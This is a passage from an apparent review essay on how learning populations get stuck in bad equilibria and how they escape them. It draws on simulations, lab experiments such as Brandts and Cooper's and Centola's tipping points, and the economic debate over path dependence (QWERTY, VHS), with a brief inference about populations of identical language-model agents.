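Small random errors in learning can also preserve enough variety, as varied learning rates do. When Wolfe and Plotkin added such errors to every update, a population with equal learning rates also ended near generous tit-for-tat. Isolated pairs didn't benefit in the same way. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9% were cooperating in fewer than 5% of rounds by step 1,240, and the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. The comparison is a little unfair to the pairs because they learned at a tenth of the speed with at most a tenth of the noise per step. Over the same distance of learning, they had about a third of the noise or less.

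Noise does help pairs cooperate in some models. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of reinforcement learners that remembered the last round, and found that chance fluctuations in what the agents learned made them more cooperative. Valuing future rewards highly, exploring little and learning slowly also helped.

Population size mainly affects how predictable the outcome is. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 25 populations at each combination of benefit, cost and variation in learning rates. With ten agents per population, some populations cooperated and others defected under the same settings. With 1,000 agents, nearly all 25 populations under the same settings had the same outcome, because large random samples start with similar spreads of strategies. More variation in learning rates made cooperation possible at lower ratios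 of benefit to cost, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough.

### Fixed pairs and changing partners

Two selfish learners usually fail to reach cooperation on their own. In an earlier study, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) started 100,000 pairs with random strategies in a donation game where the benefit to the recipient was twice the cost to the donor. Each learner tried small changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began in mutual defection never left it, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost.

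In a fixed pair, each learner can only respond to the partner it has. If that partner isn't reciprocal enough, the learner cooperates less, and no third agent can make cooperation worthwhile again. Two unconditional cooperators therefore end up defecting, while two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating keep cooperating.

Replacing one of the two selfish learners with a different kind of learner let almost all pairs escape mutual defection. The replacement tries to raise the pair's total payoff when both earn about the same, and to narrow the gap when they don't. Starting from mutual defection, it occasionally cooperates at a loss and learns to do so conditionally, until cooperating becomes the selfish partner's best response. If agents can also switch learning rules based on the payoffs each rule earns, selfish learning still wins when rules change about as fast as strategies, but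 the other rule regularly takes over when rules change more slowly.

Selfish learners can also do well if they keep changing partners. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 learners playing a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1. When each agent got a new random partner before every learning step, the average first fell, then rose unevenly to 3. As in the later simulations, agents at first tended to move towards defection, but some agents close to tit-for-tat remained and gave the others a reason to cooperate.

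These 1,000 agents all had the same learning rate, so varied rates can't be necessary for recovery. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the earlier success to the brief, random encounters. This is probably only part of the explanation, because an equation for an infinite population, in which the luck of individual encounters averages out, predicts nearly the same rise in payoffs. The two models also differ in their payoffs and starting strategies. The earlier model mostly drew strategies from a distribution that favours extreme values. With reactive strategies, that distribution would give about 4% of agents a p above 0.9 and a q below 0.1, compared with 1% under an even spread. An even spread also led to high payoffs in the earlier model, but took about ten times as long.

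Changing partners doesn't help in every game. In a version of Battle of the Sexes, fixed pairs quickly came close to the best average payoff because they could settle which of them would give way. Agents who kept meeting strangers had trouble doing so.

### Imitators who go in circles

Agents who copy successful strategies can recover cooperation and then lose it again. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations with three strategies cycle from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperating, and back again. Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator does about as well as the rest, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. The population can still do well on average, because it can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat.

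In Imhof and Nowak's later model, a new strategy can be any reactive strategy. Its chance of taking over depends on how well it does against the current one, according to *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*. Wolfe and Plotkin report that this population also alternates endlessly between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

Whether a population recovers cooperation depends heavily on how often agents try new strategies. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated 100 imitators who could always defect, always cooperate or play generous tit-for-tat. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 70% of what its partner gained. When agents picked a strategy at random in fewer than about 0.4% of updates, almost everyone defected almost all the time. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, cooperation reached roughly 90%. Random choice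 kept introducing defectors, which gave generous tit-for-tat a slightly higher payoff than unconditional cooperation and so stopped unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for defectors to exploit. Occasional offences sustain punishment in the same way in Boyd and Richerson's model of norms. Random choice also introduced generous players into populations of defectors, where they sometimes became numerous enough to spread.

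Cooperation collapsed again at somewhat higher mutation rates, so more variety isn't always better. But Tkadlec and colleagues point out that the rare mutations in many theoretical models may be unrealistic, because people in experiments try new strategies far more often.

### What this suggests about near-identical agents

None of these simulations used language models, so applying the results to them is inference. A population of copies of one model, all trained with the same settings, looks more like the equal-rate population than the varied one. If the results carry over, such copies would be less likely to recover from a shared disturbance, such as an update that made all of them slightly too forgiving. Restarting a large population with the same settings would probably not help, because the outcome would be nearly the same each time.

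However, copies may diverge if each learns from its own encounters, and their different experiences could act like the noise that helped Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population recover cooperation. This is less likely when all agents share one set of learned parameters, as Weng and Lee's 900 agents did, because a change to those parameters affects every agent at once and leaves no slow learner with the old behaviour. That is close to the situation in the no-recovery theorem.

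Adding variety at random might not be enough to restore cooperation. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, studied networks of imitators who differed in how many neighbours they consulted and how much weight they gave their own results. On networks where some agents have many more links than others, cooperation generally did best when the well-connected agents consulted more neighbours and relied more on their own results, and the reverse arrangement usually hindered it. When everyone had the same number of links, these differences hardly mattered. *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (2023) reports that letting agents revise their strategies at different rates also strongly affects cooperation, especially when links are unevenly distributed.

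Wolfe and Plotkin's agents also know exactly how a small change in their strategy would affect their payoff against the whole population, which real learners have to estimate. They use reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* shows that, in a different model of gradual change, cooperation only rises or only falls with reactive strategies, but can rise and fall several times when agents also take their own last move into account. Wolfe and Plotkin add that a richer set of strategies would include extortionate ones, which might change what happens after forgiveness collapses.

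The model also fixes each agent's learning rate permanently. During the collapse, a slow learner keeps cooperating with partners who have already stopped, so it tends to earn less than a fast learner that began with the same strategy. If agents could copy the learning rates of higher earners, or owners could raise their agents' rates, the slow learners might disappear before the population needed them. None of these studies tested this.

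## Ways out of a bad equilibrium and how well they have worked

Some populations recover without anyone planning it. The apple harvesters in Perolat and colleagues' simulation recovered once they benefited from shutting one another out. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners recovered because the slow learners were still reciprocating, and in Vazquez's pairs one patient agent was enough for recovery. When a population doesn't recover by itself, someone has to intervene. The intervention can be to change conditions temporarily, commit a few members to the better behaviour, get everyone to switch at once, change the payoffs permanently, or replace the way the agents learn.

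Which of these can work depends on the game. A temporary push can be enough in a coordination game, but not in a social dilemma.

### Exploring more, then less

A careless spell can move stag hunters from the better state to the worse one. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, use the same effect to move a population the other way. Their example has two populations whose members meet in pairs, one from each:

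| | Second population: A | Second population: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First population: A** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First population: B** | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

All-A and all-B are both equilibria, with total payoffs of 12 and 9 per pair. The two populations start near all-B. The first population has an exploration rate of 1 and the second has a rate of 2, so about 5% of the first and 14% of the second choose A.

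The designer raises the first population's exploration rate and leaves the second's alone. As the rate climbs to about 1.5, the share choosing A in the first population grows to roughly a quarter. Just beyond that, the resting point near all-B disappears, and the populations move to the only remaining one, where most of the first population chooses A. After the designer lowers the rate back to 1, 99.7% of the first population and 73% of the second end up choosing A, although both exploration rates are the same as at the start.

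A flat tax can have the same effect because it shrinks every difference in payoff, which makes agents less responsive to those differences. In the tax version of the example, the second population pays 50% throughout and the first pays 80% for a while. Under the same equations, a temporary tax of about 34% on the first population would be enough.

Total payoff rises from about 7.5 to 8.7 per pair, but while the average payoff rises from 4.2 to 7.3 in the first population, it falls from 3.3 to 1.5 in the second. The winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the mechanism doesn't require them to.

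Temporarily raising one population's exploration rate can also do harm. While the first population explores heavily, its members choose A and B in fairly similar numbers, and the second population does better with B against that mixture. If the second population's exploration rate is below about 1.44, it settles on B, and the first population follows when its own rate falls again. Above 1.44, the first population's strong preference for A determines the outcome. Suppose the second population's rate is 1 and both populations are already near all-A, with a total payoff of 10.6. Raising the first population's rate to 5 and lowering it again would leave both near all-B, with a total payoff of 8.7.

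So the designer has to know the payoffs on both sides, how carefully each side chooses, and which equilibrium the populations now occupy. The method also can't reach every good equilibrium. Yang and colleagues' theorem excludes games in which exploration favours the worse equilibrium for both sides, such as the stag hunt from the Background, where a designer would have to change the payoffs for a while instead.

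### A bonus that ends

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good* (journal version 2006), tried this with people. Groups of four students played the employees of a "firm" for 30 rounds. Each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and received

200 − 5 × own effort + bonus rate × lowest effort in the firm.

For the first ten rounds the bonus rate was 6. If all four employees in a firm chose an effort of 40, each earned 240, only 40 more than an employee earned by choosing 0. An employee who went from 0 to 10 needed to be 94% confident that each of the other three would choose at least 10 to expect to break even. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

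The experimenters then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. Of the 38 firms that were at 0 and got a higher rate, 15 had all four employees at 40 by round 20, and 11 were still at 0. Firms whose rate stayed at 6 didn't improve, so the pause and the new announcement alone can't explain the improvement in the others.

A large bonus worked no better than a small one. A rate of 14 lowers the confidence an employee needs from 94% to 71%, while a rate of 8 lowers it only to 85%. But 8 of the 14 stuck firms reached full effort at rates of 8 or 10, compared with only 7 of 24 at a rate of 14. Brandts and Cooper think the bonus mattered mainly as a signal of when to try for 40, which most employees already knew would be better for all of them. Firms did better when more of their employees raised their effort sharply in the first round after the announcement.

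In ten firms, the rate rose to 14 for ten rounds and then returned to 6. Two of these firms had never raised their effort above 0. Four kept the effort they had reached under the bonus, although it fluctuated at first in two of them, and four slipped to a lower level. Average effort in this group fell sharply, though not to where it was before the increase, so the paper's summary that cuts "have little effect on behavior" is too optimistic here. When the rate fell only from 14 to 10, average effort rose.

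By the paper's formula, the firm, which pays the bonus, earns 100 at zero effort, 260 at full effort with a bonus rate of 14, and 1,540 at full effort with a bonus rate of 6.

These were small groups, and their members could see everyone's effort. Van Huyck and colleagues' larger groups collapsed again once effort stopped being free. Brandts and Cooper report that turnarounds were much rarer when employees saw only the lowest effort. Waiting also made things somewhat worse, as employees who had been through 20 bad rounds instead of ten gave up sooner when they tried a higher effort. A temporary bonus is therefore a good remedy for a small group in a coordination game, but I would not expect it to work in a large one unless members can see that others have raised their effort.

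### A committed minority

Members who keep to a new behaviour even when it hurts them can also get the rest of a population to adopt it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many such members are needed. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members named a pictured face, earning money if they typed the same name and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the experimenters then joined and always used the same alternative name.

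In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary members adopted it. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with more.

A committed quarter can be enough because people judge from small samples, even though an ordinary member does better with the old name as long as most others use it. Suppose each person remembers the last 12 encounters, uses whichever name was more common in them, and tosses a coin after a tie. If 20% of the population is committed, only about 1% of the others remember enough uses of the new name to adopt it, and the process stalls there. If 25% is committed, about 3% of the others adopt it at first. The rest now meet these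 converts too, so the share rises to 5%, then 7%, and keeps growing. For a large population, the tipping point calculated this way is about 24%, very close to the 24.3% in the simulations by Centola and colleagues.

They stress that 25% is not a universal number, and the stag hunt shows why. Neither name was better or safer than the other, whereas hunting stag is the better choice only when more than 60% of the population does it. With the same memory of 12 encounters, committed stag hunters would have to make up about 38% of a population to move it away from everyone hunting hare. Until the others followed, each committed stag hunter would get an average payoff of about 1.1 instead of 1.5. Committed hare hunters would need to make up only about 14% to move a population away from everyone hunting stag, so a committed minority can more easily make this population worse off than better off.

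Ashery and colleagues, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), measured the smallest committed group that could overturn the majority's choice of name in a similar game among language-model agents. They did this separately for each model, and for Llama-3-70B-Instruct they also compared a majority using a name that the population tended to favour with one using a less favoured name. The result depends on the model and the convention, so the human figure of 25% can't be used to predict the size needed in a population of AI agents. It also depends on how long the minority is given, because for most models a minority counted as large enough only if it succeeded within 30 rounds of the whole population.

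In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, ordinary agents sit on a network and copy the majority of what they have recently seen around them, keeping their current convention in a tie. When the committed agents stayed in one place, they had to make up about 25% of the population. When they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, about a tenth of that was enough, and given enough time the new convention nearly always took over. Longer memories slowed the change. With frequent movement, agents who remembered ten earlier steps needed 5,000 steps to become as easy to tip as agents without memory were after 200.

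Success is nearly certain in large part because some agents in the model never give up the new convention, while none are equally committed to the old one. As in the naming games, neither convention is better than the other. Committed agents don't help in a social dilemma, because a committed cooperator in the donation game gives its partners a benefit of 2 without changing their incentive to defect.

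### Moving at the same moment

If enough agents switch together, none of them has to bear the early losses. In the stag hunt, agents can pledge to hunt stag once 70% of the population has signed. Signing carries little risk, because signers keep hunting hare until the threshold is reached, and after that each of them wants to keep the promise.

The best-known historical example is the end of footbinding in China, where families had bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that this was a convention of the marriage market, in which a family that stopped while others continued put its daughter's marriage at risk. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing,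 the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% to zero in about 30 years.

The second promise lets a small group start the change. If stag hunters have more than 60% of their encounters with one another, they do better hunting stag than hare, even when hardly anyone else hunts stag. Families who marry among themselves are in the same position, and each new member makes the association more attractive to the next.

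Mackie's account fits the speed of the change, but there is a serious alternative explanation. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that binding kept young girls at handwork such as spinning, and that it declined when factory textiles made this work less valuable. If they are right, the payoffs had changed as well, and the pledges may have sped up a change already under way.

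Sweden's change of driving side is a clearer case. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters wanted to keep driving on the left, although Sweden's neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheel on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963. Early on 3 September 1967, drivers stopped, moved to the right-hand side of the road and set off again at five o'clock. Accidents fell for a while but returned to their earlier level within about two years. Drivers needed no bonus to keep right afterwards, because anyone who drove on the left would have met oncoming traffic.

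A central switch needs an authority that can reach everyone and a date that everyone finds credible. A poll can sometimes partly substitute for these, as it did for five of the six groups that Andreoni and colleagues polled about their preferences. In a social dilemma, a simultaneous start doesn't help by itself, because each agent gains by breaking its promise the next day, so the promise has to be binding.

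### Contracts and rewards

A binding promise changes the payoffs in a social dilemma. Suppose two players of the donation game sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 0.5 instead of 2, while cooperating with one still earns 1. Cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, and once both cooperate, neither pays the penalty. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave reinforcement learners the option of such contracts. They proved that every equilibrium of a standard kind is socially optimal if the choice of contracts is rich enough and everyone can observe the whole situation. In simulated traffic, pollution and shared-resource problems, their learners also did better with contracts than without them.

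Such contracts work only if someone observes defections and enforces payment. In larger groups, an agent may also prefer to stay outside while the others bind themselves. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed removes that temptation, but it lets a single agent block the agreement.

An outside institution can instead pay cooperators, but paying them too much can lower welfare. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study a population of imitators in the donation game and measure welfare as the agents' payoffs minus the institution's spending. They prove that if each unit spent adds exactly one unit to a cooperator's payoff, welfare rises with the size of the reward up to a single peak and then falls.

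That result shows less than it seems to, because its welfare measure covers only the period in which both behaviours are present. It leaves out the welfare from full cooperation once cooperators have taken over. A larger reward makes them take over faster, which shortens the period counted. When the transfer wastes nothing, paying more does not itself reduce welfare.

When part of the money goes to waste, however, the rise and fall is real. Take 100 imitators with c = 1 and b = 2, and let a cooperator receive 0.8 for every 1 the institution spends. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for the long-run frequency of cooperation, with a selection strength of 1 and very rare random changes, then gives:

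| Spending per cooperator | Share of time at full cooperation | Average payoff minus spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 0.00 |
| 1.3 | 88% | 0.65 |
| 1.35 | 99.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.00 |

When the reward per cooperator is below about 1.28, it doesn't cover what an agent loses by cooperating, and almost nobody cooperates. Slightly above that, almost everybody does, and any further spending is wasted. At a reward of 5, everyone cooperates but the society is no richer than if everyone defected, and an institution that judged its success by the cooperation rate wouldn't notice the problem.

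Nguyen and colleagues also find that rewards usually give higher welfare than punishments. In a population of 100, this holds at any level of spending, provided the two are equally efficient and their efficiency is at least about 9%. But here too the measure leaves out the state of full cooperation, where a reward costs money in every round and a punishment costs nothing because there is nobody to punish. Punishment could easily give higher welfare in a population that will spend most of its time in that state.

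Permanent incentives are the natural remedy for a social dilemma. They work in a coordination game too, but there they cost more than necessary.

### Learners that anticipate other learners

A designer who controls the learning algorithm can change it instead of the payoffs. Ordinary learners treat their partners' behaviour as fixed and move towards actions that have a higher payoff against it. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) also calculates how the learner's own behaviour will change its partner's next learning step. In a stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag more often makes stag more attractive to its partner, so LOLA gives the agent an added incentive to hunt stag.

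*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 agents who met a random partner at every step and chose to hunt hare or stag. Hunting hare always gave a reward of 1, and hunting stag together gave more. All agents started out roughly undecided. A population of ordinary learners ended with everyone hunting hare, while a population of LOLA learners ended with everyone hunting stag.

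The results were less encouraging when only some agents used LOLA. With a shared stag worth 1.8, more than 86% of the agents had to use LOLA before the whole population chose stag. This threshold falls as stag becomes more valuable and reaches zero at a payoff of 2, where undecided agents no longer have a reason to prefer hare.

Self-interested owners also probably would not choose LOLA here. An agent that hunts stag to influence its partner's learning bears the loss itself, but among 200,000 agents it will probably not meet that partner again for a very long time, so the benefit goes to others. Adopting LOLA is therefore a bit like contributing to a public good, and it suits a single designer who controls most of the population better than it suits independent users. LOLA also does not always improve outcomes. In Hawk-Dove, a game about fighting over food, two LOLA learners playing only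 each other both became too aggressive and got lower payoffs than ordinary learners, although the large population eventually reached the usual equilibrium.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured how far a related method shifts the border between basins. They started two learners in a stag hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of initial strategies. Ordinary learners reached cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points, and learners using the method from 42.6%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, success rose from 8% to 37%. The method anticipates both the agent's own later learning and its partner's. Anticipating only the agent's own learning changed nothing, so the gain came from anticipating the partner's.

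Permanent anticipation can pull agents slightly away from the equilibrium they were aiming for. Switching it off once they are inside the right basin of attraction fixes this. In the stag hunt, the switch did not reduce the success rate, which was 42.5% of runs with it and 41.25% without it.

The method did poorly with neural networks. In a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players must cooperate, the variant that only anticipated its partner had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for a standard algorithm. But one of its 25 runs scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.09. The full method scored 2.71, and when the researchers turned anticipation off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task. Shcherbinin and colleagues say that the signal is fragile.

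Both studies test which equilibrium learners reach from a mixed start, and the extra successes on the grid lay mostly along the old border. Neither shows that anticipation can rescue a population in which everyone already hunts hare, so they are better evidence that it can prevent a bad equilibrium than that it can end one.

### Guaranteed efficiency, eventually

Some learning rules are proven to escape from any starting point. Pradelski and Young (2012), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed one for agents who see only their own payoffs. In almost any game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, agents who follow the rule spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, provided they experiment rarely enough. They therefore mostly hunt stag together in the stag hunt, but mostly defect in the donation game, where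 mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

*Achieving Pareto Optimality through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2014) gives a learning rule under which agents spend most of their time at the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action and very rarely tries another. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and picks actions at random. After each random action, it may become content again, with a probability that rises steeply with the payoff it just received. Poor outcomes seldom make every agent content at once, so the group keeps searching until it finds a good one.

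In the donation game, two such agents would mostly cooperate because they have stopped looking for something better, even though defecting is still the best reply. The proof covers only groups in which every agent follows the rule.

The rule can be very slow. Its proof assumes that content agents experiment with a probability of at most εⁿ per round, where n is the number of agents and ε is a small number. The guarantee gets stronger as ε shrinks. With two agents and ε = 0.01, each experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. If both are stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt from the Background, with payoffs divided by 4 to fit the rule's scale, it takes about 5,000 rounds on average before either tries anything else. In the long run they hunt stag together more than 90% of the time. With ten agents and the same ε, the first experiment comes after about 10¹⁹ rounds on average, or 300 billion years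 at one round per second.

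## How much lock-in there is: the dispute over path dependence

Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often real populations get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Most of their examples come from technology, where people gain by using what others use.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how early luck can leave a market with the worse of two technologies. In the model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time, and each permanently chooses A or B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it. Half the adopters lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order.

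Say that A-leaning adopters get 10 from A and 9 from B, that B-leaning adopters get 7 from A and 10 from B, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. In a tie, people follow their own leaning. One possible run is:

| Adopter | Leans towards | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 0 |
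| 3 | A | 11 | 10 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 10 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 10 | A | 3 |
| 6 | A | 14 | 10 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 |

The seventh adopter prefers B but picks A, because A's lead of four outweighs a preference worth three. From then on everyone picks A. If B had got two ahead first, everyone would have picked B from then on. Until A is four ahead or B is two ahead, each adopter is equally likely to pick A or B, so A wins a third of the time, and it takes eight adopters on average to decide the winner.

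B is the better technology for this population, since the average adopter would get 1 more if everyone used B than if everyone used A. The worse technology therefore wins one time in three. When it does, B-leaning adopters get 3 less than they would if B had won, but A-leaning adopters get 1 more.

A subsidy for B has to exceed 1 to persuade the seventh adopter to choose B. Once A has 99 adopters and B has one, the subsidy has to exceed 95 to win over even an adopter who leans towards B. Arthur concludes that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, but that large ones can drive out the dominant technology.

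In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) acknowledges that the model simplifies adoption. In the model, adopters can't wait, they don't need to predict what later adopters will do, and nobody owns either technology. He also notes that both technologies may survive if the benefits of wider adoption run out.

### The keyboard

The economist Paul David gave the most famous example in 1985. In 1873 the typewriter designer Christopher Sholes chose the QWERTY layout to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY, which gave employers a reason to keep buying them. August Dvorak's layout of 1932 was reportedly 35% faster, but few people learned it because the machines were hard to find, and they stayed hard to find because so few typists could use them. David repeated a claim that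 retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of starting.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard was poor. The US Navy ran the best-known favourable trial in 1944, apparently with August Dvorak's involvement, and left an incomplete account of its methods. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who had retrained on Dvorak progressed more slowly than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY.

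The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with a coordination problem. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, a large firm could have profited by converting its own offices, because an employer that buys its own typewriters and trains its own typists doesn't need anyone else to switch. Today a typist can change the layout alone in the settings of most computers, but few do. That could be because the gain is small or because relearning is tedious, but it's hard to blame a lack of coordination.

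### When is a loss an error?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- **First-degree path dependence:** early choices have lasting effects, but nobody loses by them. Arthur mentions an old clock in Florence cathedral whose hands run anticlockwise. Clocks could all have run that way, and we would be no worse off.
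- **Second-degree:** a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** people knew, or could have known, that another arrangement was better, and could have reached it for less than it was worth, but they didn't.

Only third-degree cases are errors that someone could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the other two kinds are common, but argue that third-degree cases should be rare, because anyone who knows of a better arrangement can profit by bringing it about.

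They illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better once more than 30 people used it. If adopters look only at their own immediate payoff, they all choose A.

Suppose that someone owns B, nobody owns A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.3 to B's payoff and 0.1 to A's. The owner can pay the first 20 adopters a total of 63 to make B as good for them as A. The next 80 adopters would then be willing to pay up to 948 in total for B. If 50 people have already adopted A, the owner must pay 207 to get B started, which is still a good investment. If both technologies have owners, the owner of the better one can afford to spend more.

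Their main historical case is the contest between two formats for home video recorders, Sony's Beta and its rival VHS. Sony launched Beta in 1975, and VHS reached American shops two years later. VHS's larger cassette let it record for longer at the same picture quality. It outsold Beta in the United States within months, and by 1983 Beta's share of the world market had fallen to 12%. IIASA, the research institute that issued the early version of Arthur's paper, describes Beta as technologically better. But Liebowitz and Margolis cite four magazine tests of picture quality. VHS won two, Beta won one, and the fourth found no difference. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, buyers abandoned the early leader for a product they preferred, which is the opposite of lock-in.

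This is a strong argument against the famous examples, but a weaker argument that lock-in is rare. Liebowitz and Margolis count organising a switch as a cost like any other, so if getting everyone to agree is too costly, staying put isn't an error. That is reasonable when judging a policy, but it makes errors rare partly by definition. A hundred hunters who find a stag hunt too hard to organise still get 1.5 each instead of 3.

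A chance to profit doesn't guarantee success either. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, most of the stuck firms that raised the bonus had not reached full effort ten rounds later, although full effort would have earned them far more.

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also apply their claim of missing evidence only to private markets, and add that less is known about other settings. Nobody owns a social norm or can charge people for adopting a better one. The groups that stayed with blue in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues are closer to that situation than to competition between video recorder formats.

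### Early events, their order and the present state

Even when no loss is involved, "history matters" can mean several things. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes them using an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After two maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds three maroon balls and two brown, so the next draw has a 60% chance of being maroon, whatever the order of the first three. The share of maroon balls eventually settles down, but it can settle at any level.

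Page calls this "phat dependence" ("phat" is an anagram of "path") because past events matter but their order doesn't. He reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too. For example, when jurors state their opinions one after another, the process is phat-dependent if each juror considers only how many have said "guilty" so far, and path-dependent if they also consider who spoke first.

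By this definition Arthur's model is only phat-dependent, because the number of people using each technology is enough to predict the next choice. The order in which adopters arrive still affects those numbers. For example, B locks in if the first two adopters lean towards B, whereas A locks in if the first four lean towards A.

If the person at the urn adds a ball of the opposite colour instead, each draw still depends on earlier draws, but the share of maroon balls always approaches one half. So the past can affect what happens next without affecting where a population ends up. Even with growing returns, where every option improves with use, an option that improves much faster than the rest can win whatever happens early on.

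Page also describes state-dependent processes, which have a limited number of possible states and in which the current state contains everything relevant about the past. If the rules stay fixed and the population can get from any state to any other, however rarely, its starting point has no effect in the long run. This applies to the stag hunters who occasionally make mistakes, although in practice a hundred of them would stay wherever they first settled. Page points out that a long-run prediction can become meaningless with so many possible states, so whether history matters can depend on the time span considered.

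He also distinguishes dependence on early events from dependence on recent ones, which affects what a remedy has to do. If people judge only by their last dozen encounters, a dozen encounters with a new behaviour are enough to replace everything they remember. But if early events shaped the institutions and skills that people still rely on, recent good experience may not be enough.

### Why the platform experiments didn't produce lock-in

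Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, ran a laboratory test for lock-in. In each contest, four players chose between two platforms. There were two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers, and each player wanted to be with many players of the other type and few of their own. For the first five rounds, the experimenters made everyone use one platform, which in many cases was the worse one. Players chose freely for the next ten rounds. In all 60 contests, the players converged on one platform, and it was never the worse one. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, again found that players moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

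The payoffs help explain why. In one version, each player earned 9 when all four used the better platform and 7 when all four used the worse one. A player who switched to the better platform alone got only 1. But a buyer and a seller who switched together still earned 7 each, so a player needed only one partner to switch without losing anything. In van Huyck and colleagues' lowest-effort groups, a player who chose high effort needed all 13 to 15 others to do the same.

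The better platform was also the safer choice. If each of the other players chose at random, a player would earn about 5.4 on average from the better platform and 3.9 from the worse one. In the stag hunt from the Background, a player whose partner chose at random would do better hunting hare.

The worse platform's head start was unusual too. The players hadn't chosen it, so their time there didn't show that they wanted to stay, and the experimenters let everyone leave in the same round. That is closer to Swedish drivers all changing sides on the same morning than to one typist using Dvorak in an office. In a blog post, Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment's payoffs don't fit some kinds of increasing returns, such as technologies that improve as people learn to use them, and that payoffs like Arthur's could easily produce lock-in.

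Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Norway and got nearly the same result. They then raised one payoff from 8 to 19, the amount a player earned as the only one of their type on the worse platform when both players of the other type were there. That situation never arises when all four players use the same platform, and the change doesn't affect any player's best choice, given what the others choose. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten rounds.

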